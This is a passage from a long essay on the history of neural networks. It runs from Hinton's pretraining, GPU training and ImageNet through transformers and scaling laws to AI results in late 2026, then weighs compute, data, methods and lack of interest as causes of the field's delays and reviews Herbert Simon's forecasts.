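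Hinton and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights on MNIST's handwritten digits. It misread 1.25% of the test digits. Among methods that used no knowledge of how images are laid out, the best support vector machine misread 1.4% and the best networks trained by backpropagation 1.5%.

These differences come to 15 and 25 digits out of 10,000, and convolutional networks had already reached 0.4%. The accuracy mattered less than the evidence that a network could learn well with three hidden layers. Other researchers soon adopted a version called pretraining, in which backpropagation made the final adjustments.

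### Graphics processors and a record with old methods

Most of these networks had only 2 to 4 million weights, partly because pretraining a larger one could take weeks on an ordinary processor.

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip designed to draw images by doing the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once. This suits neural networks, because a computer can calculate the weighted sums of all the units in a layer at the same time. A few groups had tried running neural networks on GPUs by 2005, but they had to express their calculations as drawing operations. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers program its GPUs in a language similar to C.

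In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used a graphics card with 240 processing cores to pretrain much larger networks. Moving numbers to and from the card could take far longer than the arithmetic, so they kept the weights on the card and sent the training examples in large batches. For a layer with 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while a two-core processor took more than a day. A four-layer network with about 100 million weights took a day to train instead of several weeks. These experiments measured speed, not how well the networks performed.

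A group in Switzerland then asked whether deep networks needed pretraining, or whether researchers had not trained them for long enough. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used ordinary backpropagation to train plain multilayer networks, which lack the shared weights of convolutional networks. Before each pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images, the computer slightly rotated, stretched and warped every image, so the network rarely received the same one twice. The computer rotated 1s and 7s less than other digits because the two look alike.

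| Hidden layers | Units in each | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,000, 500 | 1.34 | 23 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.26 | 44 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.69 | 67 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.11 | 115 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 1,000 in every layer | 8.86 | 108 | 0.44% |

The best network made 35 errors in 10,000, and its second guess was right for 30 of the 35. The previous record was 39 errors, and a difference of four is too small to mean much by itself. It was more surprising that such a simple method could match the complicated ones. In 2003, a plain network with one hidden layer of 800 units had made 70 errors.

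Training the best network would have taken around six months on an ordinary processor, but the GPU ran backpropagation about 40 times faster. In 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues lowered the error rate to 0.31% by combining several networks (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*).

### Better starting weights and rectified units

Pretraining also turned out to be a computationally intensive way to give a network good starting weights. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) studied what goes wrong when training starts from random weights. Their main test, of a kind familiar to Rosenblatt, required a network to identify one or two shapes (triangles, parallelograms or ellipses) that varied in size, position and orientation.

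In networks built from the S-shaped units of the 1980s, whose outputs run from 0 to 1, the last hidden layer's outputs soon got stuck near 0. Glorot and Bengio suggested that the earlier layers start out computing nothing useful, so training at first reduces the error by pushing the last hidden layer toward 0, which limits its effect on the output. The curve is almost flat there, so little of the error signal gets through. Networks with four hidden layers recovered after about 100 passes, but those with five never did. Units whose outputs run from −1 to 1 avoid this particular problem because their curve is steepest at 0.

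The size of the starting weights matters too. In a network with n units per layer, each unit adds up n independent signals from the layer before, each multiplied by a random weight. The variance of the sum, a measure of its spread, is n times the variance of the weights times the variance of the signals. Researchers usually drew the weights evenly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, which has a variance of 1/(3n). Each layer therefore cut the variance of the signals to a third, and the error signal shrank in the same way going back. After five layers, a typical signal was about a sixteenth of its original size.

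Signals keep their size going forward if the weights have a variance of 1/n, where n is the number of units in the layer before. The error signal keeps its size going back if n is instead the number in the layer after. Glorot and Bengio compromised by drawing the weights from a range of

±√6 / √(units in the layer before + units in the layer after).

For two layers of 1,000 units, this rule gives starting weights within ±0.055, compared with ±0.032 under the usual rule. Cireşan and colleagues had started all their weights within ±0.05 and used a slightly steeper activation function. By the same calculation, the typical size of the signals in their network with nine hidden layers of 1,000 units changed by only about 4% per layer at the start of training. So their old-fashioned method already used starting weights of about the right size.

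Changing the units also helped. A rectified unit outputs its weighted sum (minus the threshold) if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. When the unit is active, its slope is 1, so it passes the error signal back without shrinking it. When it outputs 0, its incoming weights do not change for that example. The unit outputs 0 below the threshold, like Rosenblatt's units, and is linear above it, like Widrow's filters. Several layers of these units can still do more than one, because different inputs activate different units.

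*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) found that deep networks of rectified units could perform at their best without pretraining, although pretraining still helped when most of the training data had no labels. *Phone Recognition with Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Tóth) found that, without pretraining, networks with four or five hidden layers of rectified units identified speech sounds as accurately as pretrained networks.

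### Speech recognition

Speech recognition was the first field in which deep networks beat a mature commercial technology. Speech recognizers of the 2000s divided a recording into short slices and scored how well each slice matched each possible sound. They computed these scores with Gaussian mixtures, which describe each sound as a blend of bell curves. Another part of the program then found the most likely sequence of words. Neural networks replaced only the Gaussian mixtures.

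The first results were modest. In 2009 Hinton's group in Toronto presented a pretrained network with up to eight hidden layers that did slightly better than the best existing system on TIMIT, a small set of recorded sentences. But Microsoft's researchers found that the two systems made very different mistakes, which encouraged them to work with Toronto on larger tasks. By 2012, groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM had all seen improvements.

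| Task | Hours of training speech | Errors, Gaussian mixtures | Errors, deep network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% |

In the last row, the older system did worse than the network despite training on far more speech. On Switchboard, Gaussian mixtures needed about 2,000 hours of speech and several additional techniques to reach an 18.6% error rate, which the network matched with 309 hours.

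The Switchboard researchers also found that additional layers helped even when they added no weights. They compared two networks that each had 45 million weights and received the same input. The network with one hidden layer got 25.7% of the words wrong, while the one with seven hidden layers got 19.6% wrong. Further refinements reduced the seven-layer network's error rate to 18.5%.

The deep networks still depended on the older speech recognizers they replaced. To train a network, researchers needed a label for the sound in each slice of a recording, and they got these labels by running an older recognizer. The more accurate that recognizer was, the better the network became.

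Pretraining contributed little. On Switchboard it lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. In the Bing experiments, doubling the unlabeled speech used for pretraining raised the share of correct sentences from 69.6% to 69.8%, while doubling the labeled speech raised it to 71.7%.

In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) concluded that with plenty of labeled data, pretraining helped mainly by giving the starting weights about the right scale, which simpler methods could also do. They admitted that their original recipe had rested on many intuitive guesses. Training had been so slow, even on GPUs, that nobody could run enough experiments to find out which parts mattered.

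### ImageNet

Computer vision changed more suddenly. ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million photographs, sorted into about 22,000 categories by people recruited online. From 2010, researchers competed in an annual contest with programs trained on 1.2 million of these photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each test photograph, and the contest counted an error only if all five were wrong.

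The winning program of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, and by 2012 the best published error rate on the same photographs was 25.7%. Like the simple perceptron, these programs mostly used features that people had designed, and learned only how much weight to give each one.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, published by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton in 2012, described a network that learned its own features. The network, which became known as AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, had about 650,000 units and 60 million weights in eight learned layers, five of them convolutional. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards, with about 90 passes through the photographs.

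| Entry in the 2012 contest | Error rate with five guesses |
| --- | --- |
| Runner-up, several classifiers combined | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet network | 18.2% |
| Five networks combined | 16.4% |
| Seven networks combined, two of which had first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |

Histories usually quote the 15.3% error rate, which was achieved by combining seven networks and using additional photographs. A single network trained only on the contest's photographs would still have won by eight percentage points, though its first guess was wrong about 40% of the time.

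Rectified units made a network of this size practical. On a smaller set of images, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a network with these units reached the same training error six times faster than one with S-shaped units.

AlexNet had 50 weights for every training photograph, so it could easily have overfitted, or memorized its examples. Krizhevsky and colleagues therefore trained it on random crops of each photograph and mirror images of those crops, which gave 2,048 versions of every photograph.

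They also used a new technique called dropout. For each training example, the computer sets the output of every hidden unit in certain layers to 0 with probability 1/2. Because any of the other units in those layers may be inactive, each unit has to learn a feature that is useful in many combinations. After training, the computer keeps all the units active but halves their outputs, so that the next layer receives about the same total as during training. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps AlexNet needed, but without it the network overfitted badly.

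AlexNet used no pretraining. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their experiments suggested they could improve the results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". They were broadly right, but very deep networks also needed a change in design. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft won the contest with 152 layers and an error rate of 3.57%. They added shortcuts that carry the input of a layer past that layer and add it to the output, so the error signal always has a direct path back through the network.

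Neural networks spread to other fields over the same years. In 2016 Google began to use them in its translation service. That year AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. By then neural networks were useful in a stronger sense than in the 1990s, because they were the usual first choice for speech, images, translation and Go.

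### The transformer

Each of these systems still did one kind of job. The design that led to general systems came from machine translation, the field that ALPAC had judged harshly in 1966. The best translation networks of the mid-2010s were recurrent. They read a sentence word by word and could not start on the fiftieth word until they had finished the forty-ninth, which wasted much of a GPU's ability to do many calculations at once.

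In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, which processes all the words in a passage together. A list of numbers, or vector, represents each word and its position. In a step called attention, every word collects information from the others:

1. Learned weights turn each word's vector into three new ones, called its query, key and value.
2. The computer compares a word's query with each word's key by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. It divides this score by the square root of the vectors' length to keep it from getting too large.
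3. It raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total, so that they become shares that add up to 1.
4. It adds up all the value vectors, each multiplied by its share.

The table shows how the network might process "it" in the sentence "The dog ignored the ball because it was tired", considering only three of the other words.

| Word | Score | e to the power of the score | Share |
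| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 3 | 20.1 | 84% |
| ball | 1 | 2.7 | 11% |
| ignored | 0 | 1.0 | 4% |

The new vector for "it" contains mostly information about the dog. If the last word were "flat", a trained network could give "ball" the largest share instead, because the vector for "it" would by then contain information from "flat". After the attention step, an ordinary network with a hidden layer processes each word's vector separately. A transformer repeats these two steps many times.

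The first transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, compared with about 26.4 for the best earlier system. These scores use BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. A similar model for English-to-French translation trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs, using a fraction of the computation that competing models required.

### Predictable improvement

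Researchers soon trained transformers to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in ordinary text. A network trained this way is called a language model. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. This first stage of training is called pretraining, as Hinton's 2006 method was, but it has little in common with that method because backpropagation trains all the layers together from the start.

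In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the loss of language models changes with scale. The loss is smaller when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. It fell along a smooth curve as they increased the number of weights, the amount of text, or the compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Some of these trends held over more than seven powers of ten.

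| Increased tenfold, when nothing else is the bottleneck | Change in loss |
| --- | --- |
| Number of weights | 16% lower |
| Amount of training text | 20% lower |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 11% lower |

The returns diminish quickly, since halving the loss by adding weights alone would take a model about 9,000 times as large. But the trends allowed a company to train several small models, extend the curve, and estimate how good an expensive one would be before paying for it. In the late 1980s, DARPA's Craig Fields had called funding large networks a gamble. Kaplan's curves made that gamble much less risky, though they did not provide the missing theory.

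The first advice drawn from the curves was partly wrong. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to train larger models and only a little to train on more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than their earlier model Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute but had four times as many weights and trained on about a fifth as much text.

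The curves also predict only a model's loss, not which tasks it will be able to do. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, could often translate a sentence or answer a question after reading a few examples, although nobody had trained it for those tasks and its weights did not change as it read. Companies then trained such models further using people's ratings of the models' answers, which made them follow instructions more reliably. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained this way, in November 2022. From about 2024, companies also rewarded models for solving mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check.

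### Late 2026

By December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, more than a billion people were using AI. The best models wrote software, searched the web, operated other programs, and worked on a single task for days.

Completing paid freelance work is a stricter test of usefulness than attracting users. In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems real freelance projects and counts how often people judge the result to be at least as good as a professional's. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model of that name succeeded on 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It still fell short of the professional standard on most projects.

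Neural networks have also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In the same month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs establish that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent efficiently for large tables. Minsky and Papert's theorems were similar in that they also showed that a restricted machine cannot compute something efficiently.

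On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, with a counterexample found by its model Claude.

### What remains of the perceptron

Today's models still consist mainly of weighted sums. Calculating these sums is most of the work that the chips that train and run the models do, as it was for the IBM 704 in 1958.

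Language models also still use a form of Rosenblatt's correction rule in their last layer, which has an output unit for every possible token. Standard training changes each weight in that layer by a step size times the error d − y times the incoming signal x, but the output y is now a probability instead of 0 or 1.

Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.2. The target is 1, so each weight into that token's unit moves by 0.8 times its signal times the step size. A wrong token with a probability of 0.5 has a target of 0, so its weights move by −0.5 times the signal times the step size. The model learns a little even when its best guess is right, because the probability of that guess is still below 1, whereas a perceptron changes only after a mistake.

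The earlier layers derive much less from Rosenblatt's work. They learn by backpropagation, which came from control theory and numerical analysis, and their units have no sudden jump in output. In a transformer, attention makes the strength of the connection between two words depend on the words themselves. The simple perceptron has no counterpart to this, because its connections have the same strength whatever the input is.

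Rosenblatt's goal of modeling the brain has largely disappeared. Engineers who build language models choose whatever design trains well on the available chips.

Some of the systems also rely on symbolic methods, which competed with the perceptron in early AI research. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against explicit logical rules. Lean's checker has no weights and does not learn from examples. It belongs to the tradition of Newell, Shaw and Simon, who in 1956 wrote a program that proved theorems in logic.

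## Which missing ingredient explains the delay

Researchers have blamed the delay on slow computers, small datasets, missing training methods, and a community that gave up too soon. All four problems existed at some point, so listing them explains little, but each explanation leads us to expect something different.

| Explanation | If it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Too little compute | Old methods should start to work once computers are fast enough |
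| Too little data | Old networks should improve with more examples, and should succeed early where examples are free |
| Missing methods | Modern methods should work well even with the old data and computers |
| Researchers gave up | The necessary parts should have been available and affordable while hardly anyone used them |

The explanation may also differ between the two delays, because a network that reads digits for a bank needs far less of every ingredient than one that recognizes objects in photographs.

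### The 1989 digit network with modern methods

Yann LeCun's 1989 digit network is a good test case because his group described it well enough for others to rebuild it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did so in a 2022 blog post, and Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turned his post into an exercise for students. The original postal digits seem to be lost, so Karpathy used the same number of digits from the MNIST collection, shrunk to the same size. He then added later inventions one after another. The table shows the results on 2,007 test digits.

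| Version | Training digits | Test errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun's network, as reported in 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| With a modern error measure and a modern rule for choosing step sizes | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| Also shifting the training images by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| Also using dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| Karpathy's copy with more data but no modern methods | 50,000 | 2.74% |
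| All the modern methods and more data | 50,000 | 1.25% |

For this network, the missing methods mattered more than the missing data. Modern methods removed about 60% of the copy's errors without any new data. Training on seven times as much data with the old methods removed only a third.

Shifting the images slightly helped most. It was also the simplest change and required no new mathematics. Rectified units made little difference by themselves, probably because the network was too shallow for the error signal to fade much.

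LeCun's network took three days to train on a workstation in 1989. Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop, some 3,000 times faster. Training with the modern methods took almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly 12 days on the workstation. That would have been slow but bearable, so LeCun's group could have had most of the improvement on the computer it already owned.

Karpathy judged every change on the same test digits, so his final figures may make the network look slightly better than it was. Even with fewer mistakes, the network could still only read digits. He also ran out of easy improvements, and to go much further he would have needed a larger network and, in 1989, a faster computer.

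### Could anyone have trained these networks in 1970?

Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method behind backpropagation in 1970. If somebody had applied it to neural networks that year, the fastest computer they could have bought was the Control Data 7600, which cost about $5 million and did about 10 million arithmetic operations per second on well-written code.

TD-Gammon, the backgammon program of the early 1990s, is a demanding test because it learned from so many games. We can estimate the work for the version that played 1.5 million games against itself:

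1. The network had about 200 inputs and 80 hidden units, and so about 16,000 weights. Judging one position took a multiplication and an addition per weight, or 32,000 operations.
2. A player has about 20 legal moves on an average turn, and the program judged the position after each of them. That makes 640,000 operations, and learning from the turn added perhaps 100,000 more.
3. A game lasts about 55 turns, which comes to some 40 million operations.
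4. For 1.5 million games, the total is about 6 × 10¹³ operations.

The Control Data machine would have needed 6 million seconds, or ten weeks. Its price, spread over five years of continuous use, was about $2,700 a day, so the run would have cost about $190,000, excluding operators and electricity. That is around four times the $40,000 to $50,000 that ONR could typically offer Rosenblatt, but a laboratory with a large ARPA contract could have afforded it. An earlier TD-Gammon, with 40 hidden units and 300,000 training games, played about as well as the best previous programs. Training it would have taken a week and cost about $19,000.

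In 1970, hardware that could perform a million operations per second cost about $500,000. The price fell to a dollar only around 2000, though online discussions of this question have sometimes assumed it was already that low in 1970. Training was still affordable at the real price, but only for a well-funded laboratory.

Other famous networks needed much less computation to train. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English, would have taken less than an hour on the Control Data machine, and LeCun's digit network about two hours. So Papert was right that the computers of 1970 could easily have run some of the famous demonstrations of the 1980s.

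In 1958, however, Rosenblatt's IBM 704 could do at most about 12,000 additions per second, so it would have needed two months for the digit network and about 160 years for the stronger version of TD-Gammon.

Even if computers of that time were badly suited to neural networks, the Control Data machine could have held 16,000 weights in its fastest memory, which had room for 65,000 numbers. A payroll program could keep its records on tape, fetch each one once, and process them all with the same few instructions. A neural network uses nearly all its weights for every answer, so they have to stay in fast memory. This memory cost roughly five to ten cents a bit in 1970, so storing 16,000 weights at 16 bits each would have cost only about $13,000 to $26,000.

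Cost would have been a bigger obstacle to using a trained network than to training it. The digit network needed about 130,000 operations per digit, so the $5 million computer could have read about 15 five-digit ZIP codes per second, at a fifth of a cent each. A postal clerk at a sorting machine could key in about one address per second for roughly a tenth of a cent. The post office would have had no reason to buy the system, even before counting the cost of scanning the envelopes and finding the ZIP codes.

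The calculation also covers only one successful run, but researchers who do not yet know the right design need many attempts. Five hundred trial versions of the digit network would have taken over five weeks and cost about $100,000. Twenty failed attempts at the stronger TD-Gammon would have occupied the world's fastest computer for almost four years.

The main things missing for these projects in 1970 were the knowledge that backpropagation could train such networks and people who wanted to try it. Lack of data would not have stopped the projects, because a few people could have labeled 7,291 digits by hand within days, and TD-Gammon produced its own examples by playing.

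### Compute from the Mark I to 2026

The same calculation gives a very different result for the networks that made the method useful in many fields. The table compares the total arithmetic used to train several systems. The 1960 figure treats the Mark I's currents and motors as if they did arithmetic, and includes its fixed wiring.

| Network | Year | Operations to train it | Time on the fastest computer of 1970 |
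| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark I, learning the alphabet | 1960 | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 seconds |
| NETtalk | 1987 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 50 minutes |
| LeCun's digit network | 1989 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 2 hours |
| TD-Gammon, 1.5 million games | Early 1990s | 6 × 10¹³ | 10 weeks |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1,600 years |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 1 billion years |
| A model trained with 10²⁶ operations | 2026 | 10²⁶ | 300 billion years |

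The last row is roughly an upper limit for most of the Claude models released in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The largest models may have used more.

No method known today would have made AlexNet practical in 1970. Even with a method a thousand times more efficient, one run would have taken more than a year and a half. This strongly supports the compute explanation for recognizing photographs. The 2010 result also supports it, because the group in Switzerland set a record on recognizing digits with old methods and a graphics card.

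By the late 1990s the answer is less clear. ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, did about a trillion operations per second and cost around $50 million. If it had run at full speed, it could have trained AlexNet in six days, about as long as Krizhevsky's two graphics cards took in 2012. The cards cost about $1,000 together.

By 1997 a government could have bought enough compute to train AlexNet, but it could not have bought the labeled photographs. ImageNet's pictures, and the workers who sorted them, came from an internet much larger than the one in 1997. Slow computers explain the delay in computer vision up to the 1990s. After that, the price of compute and the lack of labeled photographs both held the field back.

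The order in which neural networks succeeded also supports the compute and data explanations. They did well at backgammon and digits in the 1990s, at speech and photographs around 2012, and at general language tasks after 2020. Each group of problems needed much more compute than the one before. Backgammon, where a program could generate its own examples by playing itself, came early. If lack of interest had been the main obstacle, we would have less reason to expect this order.

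### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea often wins because it suits the hardware and software of its day, not because it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors were built to follow varied instructions one after another. This suited symbolic AI better than neural networks, which need the same multiplication and addition done many times at once.

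Her best example is a 2012 experiment in which Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. A year later, another group reported doing the same with two processor cores and four graphics processors. The idea had hardly changed, but the price had fallen so far that many more laboratories could try it.

Engineers had already tried to build suitable machines, but parallel hardware by itself was not enough. In the 1980s, Thinking Machines made computers with thousands of small processors, partly with neural networks in mind. One of its builders recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that the machine was "thousands of times too slow to really make it work".

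The 1960s are harder to fit into Hooker's account. Rosenblatt's Mark I, SRI's Minos and Widrow's Madaline were all special hardware for neural networks, but research on neural networks still declined. The hardware probably did some harm, because each machine committed its builders to a design that nobody yet understood. Symbolic AI later declined too, even though it had special hardware in the form of Lisp machines.

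The argument works better for chips that sell in large numbers for another purpose. Video game players paid for the development of graphics processors, so these became cheap and fast without help from neural network researchers. This was luck in Hooker's sense, though researchers still had to notice that they could use the chips.

### Hinton's own list

In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Geoffrey Hinton said that backpropagation had made poor use of several hidden layers because computers were thousands of times too slow and labeled data sets hundreds of times too small. The networks had also been too small, and their starting weights were usually so small that the error signal died out on its way back. Many people had concluded in the 1990s that the method itself could not do better.

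Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo give another version of his list, in which computers were "millions of times too slow" and datasets were thousands of times too small. This version adds that researchers used "the wrong type of non-linearity", meaning the S-shaped units that rectified units replaced.

LeCun's workstation did about 250,000 operations per second in 1989, and AlexNet's graphics cards did about a trillion, or four million times as many. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million photographs, about 165 times as many examples as LeCun had digits. So for the step from digits to photographs, the better estimates are "millions" for computer speed and "hundreds" for the amount of data.

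Hinton had spent decades defending neural networks, so he had a reason to blame the delay on computers. But his lists also include mistakes in method, such as the use of S-shaped units, which he had used himself.

He also admitted that support vector machines were a sensible choice for many problems. When each example has fewer than a hundred noisy measurements and the underlying pattern is fairly simple, the main difficulty is telling structure from noise, and ordinary neural networks were not especially good at that. Images and speech have many more measurements and a complicated structure, which a network with several layers can learn. So a researcher who left neural networks in the 1990s to work on small statistical problems did not give up too early.

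Such causes are easy to find after a revival. In 1989 the science writer Naomi Freundlich wrote in Popular Science that neural networks had come back largely because of cheap memory, faster computers and better learning rules. All three had improved, but within about ten years most machine learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks again. Nobody could have worked out from her explanation how much faster computers still had to become.

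### Measuring the share of better methods

Several recent studies estimate the effect of better methods separately from that of more compute, usually by measuring how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. It then compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, to estimate how much ability extra compute adds when the method stays the same. It attributed any further improvement in later models to better methods. By this measure, the compute needed for a given level of ability fell about sixfold per year. But the estimate depended heavily on which family of Meta's models it used, and the plausible range ran from no improvement to a factor of 50.

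An earlier estimate had put the total gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without many of the inventions of that period, and could account for a gain of less than a factor of ten. Adding other published estimates brought the total for small models to less than a factor of 100.

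Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with long short-term memory, the recurrent design from 1997. The older design needed about 8 times as much compute to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If this trend continues up to about 10²² operations, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest models had only about 29 million weights. *Algorithmic progress in language models (2024)* had estimated that the switch reduced compute by a factor of only 7, and that more compute probably accounted for most of the recent gains.

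Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that a method of this kind can even do harm at small scale. Someone who tests it on a small computer may reasonably reject it.

Data can also account for gains that people attribute to better network designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired training recipes and text collections from different years. For small models, switching from 2019 to 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from 2019 to 2025 recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They warn against concluding that the recipes mattered less, because many of them helped keep very large training runs from breaking down.

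The newest evidence comes from Anthropic, which trains such models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan said that most of the 2026 Claude models used relatively modest compute because methods had improved rapidly. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, because later training with rewards had improved them.

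These studies give different shares, and even if they matched, they could not settle the question for the earlier period. They all start from networks that learn by backpropagation, with enough text and fast enough chips to train them. In the 1960s there was no working method to measure improvement from, so saying that methods improved by some factor per year would have had no clear meaning.

But the idea that a method's value depends on scale does help explain the 1960s, because backpropagation is an extreme example. Its advantage over changing one weight at a time, as Minsky's "jitters" machine did, grows with the size of the network. Backpropagation reduces the computation by a factor of only about five for the smallest XOR network, which has nine weights and thresholds, but by about 9,000 for NETtalk and about 30 million for AlexNet. Researchers who could run only tiny networks had much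 less to gain from finding backpropagation.

### How many years did lack of interest cost?

The best evidence that researchers gave up too early comes from the 1970s and early 1980s. Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but the paper that made it popular appeared twelve years later, in 1986. A computer from before 1974 could have trained NETtalk in an hour. More interest in the method could have brought the demonstrations of the 1980s forward by most of those twelve years.

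It would have brought the products forward by less. A bank needs a machine that is cheap to run, not just possible to train, and computers in the late 1970s were still too expensive for most such work. The check reader also came ten years after the 1986 paper, even though neural networks were popular for much of that time.

Lack of interest probably added only a few years to the second delay. Nvidia made its graphics processors easy to program in 2007, the ImageNet contest began in 2010, and AlexNet won it in 2012. Researchers could hardly have moved faster once they had both the processors and the contest. A larger community might have collected labeled photographs sooner, or made better use of the hard-to-program graphics processors of the early 2000s, but it could not have made the chips of 1995 fast enough at a price laboratories could afford.

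The explanations therefore apply to different periods. Until the early 1970s, the main problem was the lack of a training method. From then until 1986, a method existed, but few people knew about it or wanted it. After 1986, the main problem for larger tasks was a lack of compute and data.

### How the causes reinforced one another

The periods overlap because each shortage made the others worse. SRI's group had no computer for its first four years, so it could test few ideas about training. Its results were weak because it had no training method, which left it with little to offer a new sponsor. Widrow's group had money but no training method, and its best people found more rewarding work on filters and antennas. When backpropagation appeared in the 1970s, hardly any neural network groups were left to notice it.

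Something similar happened in the 1990s on a smaller scale. With little data and slow computers, a network with many layers did no better than a support vector machine and was harder to train. Researchers sensibly chose the easier method, which left fewer people to discover that the starting weights were too small. That mistake was easy to correct, but no one explained it clearly until Glorot and Bengio did in 2010.

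After 2012 the same process worked in neural networks' favor. Good results attracted money, which paid for more compute and data. Researchers could then run larger experiments, which made it easier to recognize which methods were worth keeping, especially those whose benefits appear only with a lot of compute.

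## How forecasts about AI methods have turned out

It took decades to work out what neural networks had been missing. People who promoted or attacked AI methods before then had to guess, and some recorded their guesses.

The same rules should apply to optimists and pessimists. A forecast with a deadline fails if the event hasn't happened by then, even if it happens later. A forecast that something "may" happen cannot fail, so it earns no credit. A forecaster's reasons should be judged separately from the forecast, because people are sometimes right by luck.

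### Promoters

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, made some of the boldest early forecasts. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that the two men expected great changes within about ten years, including a computer becoming world chess champion by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

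Simon went further in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's forecast that in "much less than twenty-five years" there would be machines technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". That meant 1985 at the latest, and the forecast failed by a wide margin. In late 2026, the best public models still fell short of a professional's standard on most freelance projects, even though all of these projects are done at a computer.

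Simon expected that people would still have jobs. He argued that the division of work would depend on comparative advantage, meaning what machines do relatively best. If computers are 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only 100 times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, companies will use them mainly for arithmetic. The share of bookkeepers among their employees will then fall, and the share of stenographers will rise. He expected people to keep the work that needs flexible use of the senses, hands and legs, or that involves dealing with other people.

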